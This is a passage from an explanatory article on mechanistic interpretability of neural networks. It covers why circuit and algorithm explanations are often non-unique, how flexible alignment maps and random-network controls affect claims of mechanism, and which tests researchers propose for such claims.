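- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
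- the network itself solves the task.

A flexible enough map can do everything the algorithm does. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations, so the map can recover the input from the activations, calculate each of the algorithm's variables, and give each one its own coordinates. After a swap, the map has to convert an unfamiliar combination of values back into activations. At least one set of activations leads to the output that the algorithm predicts, so the map can produce that set.

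Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it from limited data. In practice, they often came close using small invertible neural networks as maps. On the two-pairs task, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% even when the analysed network had random weights.

They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The IIA was at or near 100% for models with random weights, which can't do the task and don't meet the theorem's last condition, so the map must have supplied what they lacked. One Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but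 the most flexible map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

Two results showed the opposite. The IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies the first object into memory, probably because the maps were still too small. The IIA was also low when the test sentences used different names from the ones used to fit the map.

### Should researchers allow only linear maps?

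The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which would exclude the trick with D₁ and D₂. That trick sometimes needs D₂ to rise from 0 to 1 when D₁ falls from 1 to 0, and sometimes when D₁ rises from 0 to 1. A linear map can't do both, because opposite changes in D₁ would move D₂ in opposite directions. The evidence from Pythia also favours linear maps, because their IIA followed the model's accuracy fairly closely and came near 100% only when training was complete.

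Restricting the maps to linear ones requires an extra assumption, that networks store the relevant variables linearly. A linear map may miss a variable that a network stores in some other way, but without the restriction there is no principled limit on how flexible the maps can be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. For example, some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences stored each symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, and no linear map separates the two.

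Linear maps can also give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have supplied part of the solution. Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of an algorithm directly to existing neurons, without a rotation, and 159 mappings still passed.

Geiger and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the standard method for finding alignment maps, respond to the theorem differently, by keeping a permissive definition. Under this definition, a system implements an algorithm if the two respond to interventions in the same way after some change of coordinates followed by some grouping of the variables. They accept that if every change of coordinates is allowed, a network implements every algorithm that fits it and solves its task. In principle, someone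 could use any of those algorithms to work out how to control the network.

They think a good explanation, unlike a merely true one, predicts new behaviour. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child checks each pair and compares the results, the same method should work for arrows that point up or down. A complicated map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that the method will work for arrows. They defend linear maps on similar grounds, because later parts of a network can easily use linearly stored information. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores one of its causal variables nonlinearly, but they expect the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of system and task.

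Their emphasis on new cases fits the failure of Sutter and colleagues' map on unfamiliar names. Their point that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to find is less convincing. Those maps were hard to find for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the search succeeded almost completely on the language models with random weights.

### Random networks as controls

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running thousands of statistical tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks, listing studies in which probes, circuits, alignment maps and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random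 weights.

It adds its own small example, in which a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on the model's activations could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, because random layers still pass on information about which words they received, and some words are more common in bad reviews. The probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model computed the sentiment.

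The simplest control is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the trained network's result is stronger than the results from all 20 of 20 randomised copies, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. For more specific controls, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels that a probe learns from, or use a copy of the network from early in training.

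Beating a random network is weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may all do so. Networks often contain backup pathways. Suppose two neurons each hold the answer and the output needs only one of them. A researcher who removes one neuron at a time would see no change and could conclude that neither matters, while one who looks for a small sufficient circuit could report either. Removing both at once would reveal the redundancy.

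*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the network it should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If the questions are swaps, and D is 0 when the answers match and 1 when they don't, the IIA is simply 1 − L(e).

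The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate, ignoring harmless differences, reaches the lowest error. If several do, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method returned. Asking more kinds of question can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. This framework requires researchers to state how much of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found remains, though it doesn't remove that ambiguity.

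### Two analysts, one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in larger models, but researchers can check whether reasonable analyses agree. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts of the same model would reach the same conclusion. The question also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic.

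Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the same task of completing sentences with the right name. The search varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a component, how to score a circuit and how large to let it be. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers the behaviour mainly depended on and whether it involved few or many components.

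Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statements were that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in early layers (41.1%), and that it depended on few components, mainly in late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Standardising the scoring method reduced disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but the statements still differed 59.4% of the time.

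Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and considered only which layers they pointed to, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2%, so the circuits found by searching agreed more than chance would explain. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, so their agreement is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

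Some of these circuits were not good explanations. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name only about half the time. The disagreement among the circuits is a different problem from the one in the XOR network, where 85 circuits were all perfect. The results still show that a circuit found by one standard analysis can't be taken as the model's mechanism. They come from one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned to test a second model but has not yet reported on it.

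### How much of a neuron group is necessary?

A more common claim is that a certain group of neurons produces a certain answer. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much can be concluded from such an experiment, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

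In the first study, a small Qwen3 model chose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the selected neurons matter for the answer. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. Yavuz found no sign that these neurons contained anything about the particular country. The model relied on a roughly constant signal from them, which a comparison with random neurons could not have revealed.

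The second study used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character?" into the two-step question. Across three models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the values of random neurons never had this effect.

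Changing the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were less common when the model was confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. A lead of 4 means the model gives the right answer about 55 times the probability of the intermediate one. Part of the pattern may arise because more subsets will overturn a small lead than a large one, whatever the mechanism. Yavuz also chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The finding still suggests that apparent uniqueness depends on both the network's mechanism and how hard it is to change the answer.

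Yavuz tested models with no more than 1.7 billion parameters, on at most 11 questions each. Yavuz looked for alternatives only among the 12 selected neurons, so a confident model could have others outside that set.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It may be easier to judge whether two networks use the same algorithm than to say what the algorithm is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

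The method makes altered copies of a network by changing only components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. It then tests whether the original network's internal representations are closer to those of an altered copy or to those of a second network. If the original and second networks use the same algorithm, the altered copy and the second network should each be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and falls to 0 if the altered copy is always closer.

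They tested it on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, even though all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

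Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit to complete sentences with the right name and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same interpretation.

The method still faces the problem of non-uniqueness. Making the altered copies requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and that question has no single answer for a network with 85 perfect circuits. Sun and Toneva also compare representations by how well a linear map turns one into the other, so their scores depend partly on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

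### Is it enough to predict and control?

Some researchers take a pragmatic view and reply that none of this matters much, because an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and change a network's behavior. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had warned that swapping activations can switch on pathways that a network doesn't normally use, which would give a false picture of its mechanism. Defenders of the method answered that its explanations still allowed them to predict and manipulate the network.

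For many purposes, it doesn't matter which of several equivalent circuits a network uses. An engineer who wants to stop a model from making a certain mistake can edit some neurons, test the result on a wide range of inputs, and keep the change if it works, whichever circuit the edit affected.

But even on the pragmatic view, researchers still need to choose between explanations. Suppose they can't tell whether a parity network flips an internal bit at every 1 or counts the 1s. Both explanations predict the same answers on ordinary strings, but only a counting network could fail on a string because it has few 1s. Anyone who wants to use the network on such strings therefore has a practical need to know which explanation is right.

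Researchers can also control a model without understanding much about how it works. Yavuz weakened a model's answers about capitals using 12 neurons that showed no sign of containing information about the countries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the pragmatic view but adds that tests of usefulness also need experimental controls, because without them an explanation can look useful when a random one would have done just as well.

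### What should a claim about mechanism have to pass?

The first check is to apply the same method, with the same effort, to random networks. If the method fits a map to the trained network, it should fit a new, equally flexible map to each random one. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 99% is little evidence that the trained network uses the proposed computation if random networks also reach 99%. For groups of neurons, a second baseline is to replace their values with values from similar inputs, as Yavuz did.

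Researchers should also score several candidate algorithms, because a high IIA for one isn't evidence against another that nobody tested, and look for interventions where the algorithms predict different outputs. For example, Zhong and colleagues removed circles from networks trained on modular addition to distinguish the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm. If several algorithms still fit equally well after such tests, researchers should report all of them.

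*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate tests of a circuit's necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Researchers remove the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour is lost, then remove everything else and measure how much remains. They should compare both results with those for random circuits of the same size, and check that interfering with the circuit doesn't damage unrelated behaviour just as badly. Backup pathways can make a real mechanism fail the necessity test, so researchers should try removing several parts together before rejecting the claim.

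The explanation should then predict what happens on inputs that weren't used to find it. These inputs should also differ in kind from the ones that were, because Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on new examples of the same kind even with random networks. Testing the maps on new names exposed the problem. Inputs outside the network's training distribution are an even harder test, and a correct explanation should predict the network's mistakes on them as well as its successes.

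A flexible map may compute the algorithm itself, even if the network does not. Researchers should therefore limit how flexible the map can be before they see the results, and report how the score changes as they relax that limit. A linear map is a sensible place to start. If only a more flexible map works, they need evidence that the network stores the variable in that form, for example that the same map works on new inputs and fails on random networks.
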